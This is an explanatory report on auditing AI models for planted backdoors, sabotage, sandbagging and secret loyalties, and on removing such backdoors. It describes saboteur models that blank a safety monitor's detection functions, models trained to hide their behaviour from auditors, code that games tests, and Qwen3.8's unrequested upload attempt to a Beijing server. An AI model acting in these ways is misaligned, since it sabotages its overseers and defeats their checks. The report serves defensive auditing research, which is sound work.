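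Anthropic's automated auditor, a version of Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seed instructions. A researcher who does this job in real release audits then had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each honest model.

The automated auditor alone would have exposed only the blatant saboteur. It gave high scores to nearly all the incriminating transcripts from the other two and summarised them correctly. But its overall reports on those two models left the evidence out, and the models' average scores looked no worse than those of the honest models. A few bad transcripts hardly affect an average. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored 10 instead of 2, for example, the average would rise by less than 0.1. All five models, including the honest ones, also misbehaved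 erratically more often than the released Sonnet 4.5, and this hid the difference between those two and the honest models.

The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those that the auditor had rated as bizarre. In one, a model had to repair a crashing safety monitor, and did so by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing. In another, a model properly refused an unauthorised request, but its reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was a test. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

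Three catches out of three show, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above 37%. The audit raised no false alarms on two honest models, but at the same confidence level the false alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. Only one person judged the models, so the result also depends on that person's skill.

These saboteurs were fairly easy to catch. They sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice, and some stated their intentions in their reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model would be much harder to catch if it did slightly worse work than it could, because each lapse would look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks, which Anthropic's automated auditors have not yet done effectively.

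### Honest models that look guilty

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that was much harder for its auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could. The red team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave honest models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

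The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and run probes on their activations. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly flagged all three honest ones, so it was right about one of the five models. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also retrain the models, and it was right about two. Retraining on one correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

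In the first phase, the blue team flagged a larger share of the honest models than of the dishonest ones. If those rates were typical, an accusation from this audit would not be evidence of guilt. Five models are far too few to establish that the rates are typical, but the game shows how easily auditors can be misled by harmless quirks, which are common in ordinary commercial models.

An auditor can guard against such mistakes by also running every test on comparable honest models. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, and the other did not. Ten questioning techniques brought out the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in both models. An auditor who had tested only the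 misbehaving models might have mistaken some of those answers for evidence of a hidden behaviour.

Kane and colleagues did find a test that told the paired models apart. They briefly retrained each model on examples that openly showed the suspected behaviour, changing only a small random share of its trainable parameters, often 3% to 10%. A model that already had the behaviour in some hidden situation learned to show it everywhere more quickly than its twin. An auditor has to guess what the behaviour is, but not what triggers it. The researchers have not yet compared the test with other methods in a realistic audit.

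### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. *AuditBench*, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere released in March 2026, instead uses an AI agent to examine 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours planted in it. The behaviours range from mild ones, such as flattering every user, to ones closer to what a government would worry about, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

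The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. They trained the models either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it, and then used one of two methods to discourage confession. Before the models were discouraged from confessing, those trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method, KTO, penalises confessions directly and reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

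The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. It investigated each model 16 times per configuration, for more than 11,000 audits in total. At the end of each audit it made at most ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

The original announcement reported a success rate of about 37% with chat alone and above 50% with the best tools. A later version of the *AuditBench* paper has slightly different figures:

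| Tool in addition to chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's turns, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

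The three best tools need control over the raw text but no access to the weights. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the weaker concealment training, and slightly reduced success on models with the stronger concealment training.

White-box tools were very useful in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

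The training method mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training. On models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that wants to hide something will presumably choose the kind of training that is harder to audit, so the lower figure is more relevant to a suspicious verifier.

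#### Evidence that the agent did not use

Tools often produced evidence of the hidden behaviour without helping the agent identify it. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The agent often neglected good tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. This explains much of the helper's benefit, because the helper generated varied prompts that the agent would not have written itself.

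Misleading output also distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. When it had Petri's summaries, the agent tested the model directly about a third as often as when it had only chat, and many of those tests followed up Petri's ideas instead of its own.

In other cases the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The active features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

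A verifier therefore has to test the whole audit, including whoever interprets the evidence. In Anthropic's sabotage audit, a person made up for the agent's mistakes by reading the worst transcripts. A more capable agent might also close some of the gap. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so these results probably understate what an agent built on a leading model of late 2026 could do.

### How much a clean result is worth

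Suppose that a verifier starts with a probability *p* that a model is compromised. If the audit has detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, then Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean result:

P(compromised | clean) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

This illustration assumes a 10% starting probability that the model has a planted behaviour, and an audit that catches half of all planted behaviours and never raises a false alarm. AuditBench's best tools succeed about half the time, but the agent gets ten guesses, so it can succeed after nine wrong ones, each of which would be a false accusation in a real audit. The benchmark also does not measure false alarms, because it contains no honest models.

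The table applies the formula to 1,000 such models, of which 100 are compromised. The last column assumes that the developer has used practice audits to prepare its models, cutting the detection rate to 5%.

| | Audit catches half | Audit catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised models caught | 50 | 5 |
| Compromised models that pass | 50 | 95 |
| Honest models that pass | 900 | 900 |
| Chance that a model that passes is compromised | 5.3% | 9.5% |

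Passing the better audit only halves the verifier's suspicion, and passing the weaker one barely changes it. A detection rate of 5% is plausible against a prepared opponent. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the black-box techniques detected nothing until the auditors knew whom the model served. To lower the suspicion from 10% to 1%, the verifier would need an audit that catches about 91% of compromised models.

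False alarms make an audit less informative. If the first audit also flagged 30% of honest models, a clean result would lower the probability of a compromised model only to 7.4%. A positive result would raise it to just 15.6%, because the audit would flag 270 honest models along with the 50 compromised ones.

Repeating an audit helps only if the repetitions fail for different reasons. If four independent audits each catch half of compromised models, passing all four would reduce the probability that a model is compromised to 0.7%. But if an audit always catches the half whose secrets are easy to find and never catches the other half, its detection rate is still 50%, and passing it a hundred times would leave the probability at 5.3%. AuditBench's results lie between these extremes. With chat alone, the agent found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but it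 rarely found the one that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

Measuring a detection rate accurately also takes more planted models than most games have used. For a verifier to be 95% confident that an audit catches at least 90% of a given kind of compromised model, the audit would need to catch 29 out of 29. Showing that it flags fewer than 10% of honest models would take another 29 honest models with no false alarms.

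### Whether planted models are realistic

All these estimates assume that models with planted secrets resemble what a capable company or state would build. They resemble it closely in one respect, because researchers train the bad behaviour in directly, as a developer planting a backdoor would. Critics often object that accidental aims arise without such training, but this objection doesn't apply when a verifier suspects a deliberate plant. Taylor and colleagues say their directly trained models represent a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. Such models may also be harder to catch than models with accidental aims, because a model that has simply learned when to underperform need not reason about it in writing.

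The main argument against relying on these tests is that researchers usually add the secret at the end, by briefly retraining a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave traces that are unusually easy to detect. A developer could instead introduce the behaviour earlier, among a large amount of ordinary data.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the planting method matters. They used seven methods to give models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. The success of four white-box tools varied widely with the method. The tools often did worse on models that had acquired the quirk during a normal stage of training than on those retrained afterwards, and generally did much worse on models that had learned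 it by imitating another planted model. The models had only about a billion parameters, but the result suggests that white-box results on ordinary planted models could be too optimistic.

However, some planted models may make an audit look less effective than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that crude retraining can damage a model's general abilities. They tested 80 published planted models that follow a hidden decision rule. On average, these kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation but only 47% of its score for how natural its written reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues also examined some of Szablewski and colleagues' models, and found that one white-box tool, which reads likely output words from a model's intermediate layers, worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original. A skilled developer would want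 to avoid such damage because customers would notice it, and avoiding it might make the secret easier for this tool to find.

Planted behaviours may also be too weak to test an audit fairly. Kane and colleagues screened smaller versions of AuditBench's models before using them, and kept seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour. If a model hardly ever misbehaves, an auditor's failure to catch it reveals little about the audit.

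Some of these problems disappear if no red team planted the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues applied their retraining test to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes pretends to have run code. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, but other researchers had used a large automated search to find prompts that did. When retraining could change only 5% of the trainable parameters, the model's level of pretence was 64% of its level after unrestricted retraining. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Natural cases like this one lack the traces that deliberate planting leaves, but nobody was trying to conceal them.

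A verifier can make its own games harder by giving the red team the full audit plan and letting the team rehearse, as a dishonest developer would. If the verifier has the suspect model's weights, it can also plant test secrets in copies of that model, so it doesn't have to assume that results from another model apply. It would still have to estimate the false alarm rate on other models, because it has no copy of the suspect model that it knows to be honest.

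## Deciding whether a suspicious behaviour was planted

An audit will eventually find odd behaviour, such as a model writing weaker code for one customer than for another or contacting an undisclosed server. The verifier then has to work out the cause. Audits also flag honest models, and even a real and harmful behaviour may have arisen without anyone planting it.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What the verifier would expect to see | What would count against it |
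|---|---|---|
| The developer planted it | A narrow condition, a payload worth having, a sudden appearance in one version | The same behaviour in unrelated developers' models |
| Side effect of alignment that a government requires | Worse results on politically sensitive subjects, across many kinds of task | A condition with no political content |
| Bias in the data | The same tendency before later training, and in other models trained on similar text | An abrupt appearance after later training |
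| A third party poisoned the data | A payload that serves someone other than the developer, and suspicious documents in a public dataset | No sign of it in other models trained on that dataset |
| Natural trojan | A trigger related to the normal task, and similar weaknesses in honest models | An arbitrary trigger with an elaborate payload |
| Ordinary error | Rare, inconsistent faults that favour nobody | Reliable repetition under one condition |

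Government-required alignment is the hardest of these to classify, because part of it is deliberate. A Chinese developer may train a model to avoid or slant certain subjects without wanting it to write bad code for anyone. But the effects of narrow training can spread to unrelated behaviour, as when models trained on insecure code began endorsing violence. A model that has learned to treat a group with suspicion might also give that group worse help.

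A developer may also discover such a side effect and decide to leave it in. The model would behave the same as if nobody had noticed, so an investigator could learn of the decision only from internal records or staff.

### Natural trojans

A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that arises in ordinary training. Reese and colleagues report that the models in the TrojAI programme often developed such weaknesses by learning false shortcuts. If nearly every picture of a cow in the training data has grass behind it, an image model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Anyone who discovers the shortcut can exploit it by adding grass to a picture of something else.

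This makes a positive result from a scanner hard to interpret. One of TrojAI's two main detection strategies was trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the suspected fault. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. But trigger inversion finds inputs that work as triggers, whether or not anyone planted them. A patch of grass that reliably produces the answer "cow" can look much like a sticker that an attacker trained the model to recognise.

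Training data can help distinguish a planted trojan from a natural one, which should have a visible source in the data. For example, if a model uses grass to recognise cows, training on more varied cow pictures should reduce that reliance. Other models trained on the original pictures without tampering should share the weakness. A planted trigger is more likely to be arbitrary, although a careful attacker could choose one that looks like a natural shortcut.

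Even this distinction can fail, because a dishonest developer could train several models honestly, search each for natural trojans, and release the one with the weakness it wanted. The training records would be genuine and the data clean. The wrongdoing would lie in what the developer knew, as with the collisions in networks that have a random first layer. The customer faces the same danger either way, because an attacker can use a natural trojan without having planted it.

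### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Matched prompts, like those that could test a model's loyalty to a senator, are also the most direct way to tell whether a coding model favours some customers. The prompts are identical except for the customer, who might be a US defence contractor in one and a Chinese contractor in the other. A consistent difference in the code rules out ordinary error but doesn't show which customer the model treats unusually, so the test also needs neutral customers and preferably contractors from several other countries. Weak code for every non-Chinese contractor would suggest a general preference for Chinese customers, whereas weak code for only the American contractor would suggest a more specific bias against American customers.

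The verifier should run the same prompts on models from other developers. If those models show the same behaviour, it probably comes from text that many developers train on. Testing earlier versions of the suspect model can show when the behaviour appeared. If it was already present after pretraining, it probably came from the bulk data. If it appeared between two later versions, that suggests a change the developer made in between. An insider or a poisoned public dataset could also cause a sudden change, so the timing narrows the search but doesn't show who was responsible.

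Specificity matters because someone who plants a backdoor wants to gain something from it. A model that inserts the same exploitable flaw whenever one condition holds gives an attacker a reliable way in. A model that makes various extra mistakes is much less useful to the attacker, since someone still has to find each one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats the focus on a particular principal as an advantage for defenders that more diffuse misalignment does not offer. However, a crude political bias can also be quite specific.

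Training records are the best evidence when the verifier can get them and has reason to trust them. They may contain the examples that taught the behaviour and the name of whoever added them.

How far any observation should move the verifier depends on how much better one explanation predicts it than the others do. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds of planting after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | planted) ÷ P(evidence | not planted).

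Suppose the verifier initially puts the chance of deliberate planting at 1%. An observation five times as likely under planting as under the other explanations raises it to only about 5%. Reaching 90% would take a combined likelihood ratio of about 900, or roughly three independent observations with a ratio of ten each. Several alarming details from the same conversation are seldom independent. An observation that is equally likely under every explanation has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate.

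### Code that gets worse for certain customers

In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when a request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% otherwise. When asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) cites both findings as early evidence of backdoors.

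The figures are better evidence of a side effect of training than of a planted backdoor, though a backdoor remains possible. Chinese models are trained to be careful about Tibet and the Uyghurs, so a side effect of that training would be expected in requests that mention them. A saboteur would gain only one extra flawed program in about twelve requests, and a missing login is easy to notice. Reliably confirming a gap of this size would take about 400 requests of each kind.

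The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials across many combinations of task and user. Its matched prompts kept the coding task identical and changed only a phrase describing the type of organisation that wanted the code and where it was or whom it served. In one test, which asked for an internal administration console, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities for a US government agency than for a generic user, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed smaller increases, and Claude's code became more secure.

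The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, including the American one. Its developer also works under Chinese information controls, so those controls don't inevitably produce the problem. The result is also evidence against the idea that Beijing has ordered every developer to weaken code for American customers. Booz Allen said that its evidence did not establish backdoors or deliberate insertion, and called the work a snapshot from one experiment. It linked the behaviour to how the developers build the models, including their use of training data subject to the information controls.

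Hirundo, the company that published Luria's article, ran a stricter test in October 2026. It had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build a web service for storing secrets, then attacked each working app with ready-made exploits. Only the description of the customer changed between prompts. There were 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for two neutral prompts, one of which mentioned a football fan club. Apps for the US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for the Chinese contractor. One leak, which lets anyone with an account read all the stored secrets, was 28% more common when the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group.

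These percentages are relative, so how much they matter depends on how often the model's apps were hackable to begin with. The table shows what a 19% rise would mean at three illustrative starting rates, with 190 apps in each group.

| If this share of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable | The US contractor's share would be | Probability of a gap at least this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
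| 30% (57 apps) | 36% (68 apps) | 24% |
| 50% (95 apps) | 60% (113 apps) | 6% |
| 70% (133 apps) | 83% (158 apps) | 0.2% |

Hirundo's three main findings also use different comparisons. One compares the US contractor with the Chinese one, another measures a particular leak in the Hong Kong group's apps, and the third compares the US contractor with neutral customers after adding an instruction to write secure code. The gap in the third comparison was 27%, based on only 70 apps per prompt. If the company chose these comparisons after seeing the results, chance would explain the findings more easily than the table suggests.

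Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. The company regards this as proof that the weakness was in the weights, which was to be expected because the model ran locally on otherwise identical prompts. The result also suggests that the weak code and the political training may be connected, which would favour a side effect over a separate backdoor. But Hirundo tested only the original and the altered model. A third version, edited just as heavily to remove something unrelated, would have shown whether any large edit closes the gaps.

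Hirundo sells this treatment, so it benefits commercially when people worry about the problem and believe the treatment works. Luria also compares the model to a sleeper agent, but researchers deliberately trained the sleeper agents in Anthropic's experiments, and nobody has shown that anyone deliberately trained this model to behave as it does. Together, the three investigations make it fairly likely that some Chinese models write less secure code for customers or subjects that Beijing dislikes, but the size of the effect is uncertain and none of the investigations establishes intent.

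### The attempted upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In an isolated test environment, Cohere had assigned the model a security analyst's task of writing a rule to detect malicious files that someone downloads with curl, a common transfer tool, and then runs.

The model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools were available and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage location in Beijing, although it had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection.

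*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cohere put the behaviour's frequency at fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and that the same prompt produced a normal detection rule on a second attempt. A single occurrence in 100,000 calls would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. Such a rare behaviour is also hard to compare across models, because another model would have to complete about 300,000 calls without an incident before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was below 1 in 100,000.

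Cohere tried to provoke the suspicious behaviour by writing the start of a command and letting the model finish it. In 23% to 36% of completions, the model wrote an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist from 0.5% to 23%. These tests show what the model tends to write after someone else has started a network command, but not how often it would start one itself.

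Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, lists several gaps in the evidence. Cohere published no equivalent results for its own or other companies' models. The upload did not include the folder listing or network settings that the model had just read. When VentureBeat, which published the article, queried the storage location, Alibaba Cloud replied that it did not exist, though it might have existed during the test. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the model generated 64 addresses in the follow-up tests, and that an Alibaba host was the most common but others included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders.

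The Beijing address attracted most of the attention but is weak evidence of planting. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for completing tasks. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, a Ukrainian news report, that if Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Either a training habit or a planted instruction would explain an Alibaba address. A competent spy might even avoid using one because it can be traced to the developer.

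Other details are harder to weigh. The model looked around the machine and then tried to send a harmless string, as an intruder might do to check for a way out. Several security specialists suggested that a confused agent might do the same to test a detection rule for network transfers, although the task concerned downloads and the model attempted an upload. The false statement about using no tools could be concealment, but KIberblick, citing The Register, reports that the model's reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, which looks more like confusion.

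After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released its raw record of the incident and a script for the follow-up tests. One initial sceptic examined them and found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious addresses but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation", and that Cohere's own models had developed strange behaviours in training.

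Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells its models to governments as a safer choice. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) says that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, and the company had not replied to VentureBeat or The Register when they published their reports. Owen's *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (15 November 2026) still described the cause as unknown.

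By Cohere's account, the model attempted an upload that nobody requested at least once, but this tells us almost nothing about intent. Alibaba is best placed to determine whether the behaviour was planted, because it could search its training environments for the name of the storage location. If the name appeared in an ordinary file-saving exercise, the innocent explanation would be very likely.

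### A model that consulted one person's views

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also mentions a frontier model that systematically looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour resembles a loyalty more than a coding flaw does, because it concerns a particular person. It also occurred in a deployed product, whereas the clearest examples of secret loyalties come from models in which researchers planted them.

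Random error is an unlikely explanation because the behaviour is described as systematic. But a model could look up a person's view without adopting it, so a verifier would have to check whether the answers moved towards that person's position. The verifier could give the model false accounts of what the person thinks and see whether its answers changed to match, then repeat the test with other public figures.

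If the answers did follow this person's views, the developer might have trained the model to defer to that person, whoever hosted the model might have added an instruction, or the model might have inferred that it should agree with the people who control it. Telling the model that a different company had built it would help test the last possibility. If it then looked up the views of that company's leader, it would have a general habit of deferring to its supposed maker. If it kept returning to the original person, a specific loyalty would become more plausible. Even then, the lookups alone would not establish that anyone had deliberately trained the loyalty in or concealed it.

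### The cost of a wrong verdict

Falsely accusing an honest developer can destroy its business and teach other developers that cooperating with auditors is dangerous. It also makes the verifier less credible when it later finds a real backdoor. If a third party poisoned the data, blaming the developer lets the culprit escape and leaves other models trained on the same data unexamined. Customers may also switch to a worse model. For example, an agency that responded to Booz Allen's findings by banning all Chinese coding models would lose Kimi K2.5, which had the best security score in the test. Between rival states, a false accusation could end an agreement that was working.

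Clearing a dishonest developer leaves the backdoor in use and shows whoever planted it that the method gets past inspection. The damage can spread well beyond the original product, including to models derived from it. More than 113,000 models derive from Qwen, for example, according to a count that Bot Mutiny attributes to Hugging Face. An official clearance may also make customers ignore later warnings.

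Let *p* be the probability that the developer planted the behaviour, *A* the cost of accusing an honest developer and *C* the cost of clearing a dishonest one. If those are the only two options, accusing has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *C*).

If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as a false clearance, the verifier should be more than 90% sure that the behaviour was planted before accusing anyone. If a false clearance would do nine times as much harm, 10% is enough. The public evidence in the Qwen and DeepSeek cases is far too weak to meet the higher threshold, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it meets the lower one.

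A verifier can usually do something other than make a public accusation. Withdrawing a model from sensitive work does far less harm than a mistaken accusation, so it requires less certainty. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products in October 2026, and a government can take such a step on general grounds of risk without determining anyone's intent. An agency can also restrict a model while it asks the developer a precise question with a deadline. For example, it could ask Alibaba whether the storage location appears anywhere in its training environments. Before asking, the agency should preserve the exact weights, software and logs so that a later update cannot remove the evidence.

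## Disarming a backdoor without finding it

A verifier who has searched a model and found nothing may still be unsure about it. If no better model is available, the verifier can try to make this one safe whether or not it contains a backdoor. There are four ways to do this:

- **Change the model** by retraining it or editing its weights, in the hope of destroying any backdoor.
- **Clean the inputs** by altering each one enough to break a trigger before the model reads it.
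- **Check each input as it arrives** and refuse those that look like triggers.
- **Limit what the system may do**, for example by cutting its network access, so that a payload can do little harm.

A company with the weights can do all four. An agency that rents a hosted model cannot change the model, but the agency can still control its inputs and what its outputs are allowed to do.

### Backdoors that survive retraining

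Retraining, which developers already use to correct bad behaviour, can fail to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of retraining on the models that inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards answers that people would prefer), and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), none of these removed the backdoor, and adversarial training often taught the model to conceal it better.

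According to the survey, safety training likely fails to remove a backdoor because it provides little signal to change the mechanism behind it. If no training example contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors for training to correct. Adversarial training can make the backdoor harder to detect, because the prompts that trainers find are usually not the real trigger. The model learns to behave well on these near misses, which might otherwise have alerted a tester, but still misbehaves on the trigger itself.

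Later experiments found that ordinary retraining can weaken a backdoor considerably without removing it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines the case of a company that unknowingly downloads a backdoored model and trains it into a coding agent. Companies do build products on models from other developers. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The researchers planted a backdoor in three Qwen models that made the agent upload a file of credentials when it read a certain comment in code. They then trained the models on clean data, first with 3,000 steps of imitating successful work and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving tasks.

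The table shows how often the backdoor worked on 100 prompts containing the trigger. The last column is for versions that the planter had prepared to withstand retraining, without seeing the company's data.

| Model size (parameters) | Before retraining | After imitation | After both stages | After both stages, if prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
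| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Imitation training produced nearly all of the effect, and reinforcement learning changed little. In a second test, which put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the difference could be due to chance. Further imitation training on the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the rate, but not to zero.

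Even a weakened backdoor may still be useful to whoever planted it. If attempts are independent, a backdoor that works 7% of the time has a 52% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, and one that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance. The models never issued the malicious command on the 100 matching prompts without the trigger, so ordinary tests would not have detected the backdoor.

The last column matters most to a verifier who suspects the developer, since a dishonest developer would expect customers to retrain the model. However, planting the backdoor cut the share of tasks the largest model solved on a standard coding benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a customer would probably have noticed. Zhan and colleagues therefore show that a backdoor can survive retraining, but not that it can do so unnoticed in a large, capable agent.

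There is less evidence about secret loyalties. In a small experiment in *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, later training broadened a planted loyalty, so a verifier can't assume that retraining is harmless.

### Planting a decoy and removing it

Training does not affect a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the training data, but a defender can use their own trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each containing several backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words that made the model switch to French or German, write positive or negative text, change the letter case, or produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

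The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger by inserting it into 1% of ordinary texts and leaving those texts otherwise unchanged. This often suppressed other backdoors too. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also disabled the French one. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no effect, so further training alone did not explain the suppression. The fixed sentences, however, survived the removal of nearly all the other backdoors and still appeared almost every time.

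Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could remove an attacker's backdoors by deliberately planting and then removing their own. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that already had a backdoor making them obey harmful requests. The defender used 200 examples to plant a decoy backdoor that caused the same behavior and 200 more to remove it. This substantially reduced the success of the original backdoor and kept the model useful, even when the original trigger was a writing style or sentence structure and the decoy's was a single word.

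The method probably works because backdoors with the same payload rely on shared mechanisms inside the model. Whatever the trigger, the model has to switch from refusing a harmful request to answering it. Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers pushed the model's activations in similar directions from the middle layers onward.

The defender therefore has to know the payload, but a verifier who has found no backdoor doesn't know it. The verifier could guess the most likely payloads, such as leaking credentials or weakening code, and plant and remove a decoy for each. But the fixed sentences suggest that a payload unlike any of the decoys could survive. A general secret loyalty would be even harder to match because it has no single payload.

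### What the TrojAI programme achieved

TrojAI measured methods for disarming backdoors in its competitions with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = [(*A*₀ − *A*₁) ÷ *A*₀] × [*C*₁ ÷ *C*₀].

Here *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the backdoor's success rates before and after treatment, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. For an honest model, the first factor is set to 1. A perfect treatment scores 1, and a treatment that breaks the backdoor by ruining the model scores badly. A treatment that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% while keeping 90% of the model's accuracy would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

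Reese and colleagues sort the methods into three families. **Sample rejection** refuses inputs that appear to contain a trigger. One team trained a network to recognise a triggered image by comparing the activations the image produced with those from 300 reference images. They trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had planted triggers. A variant repaired the activations instead of refusing the image. The table compares both with a simple method that deletes some of the model's weights.

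| Method | Backdoor success afterwards | Accuracy of honest models afterwards | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights | 24% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Repairing activations | 7% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both) |

These are good results, but the network had learned from many models with known triggers, all of them patches added to an image. It also needed suitable reference images. In a separate test, using reference images from a different domain raised the backdoor's success rate after repair from 18% to 29%. A verifier could plant backdoors in language models and train such a network on them, but could not be sure that the real backdoor resembled the planted ones.

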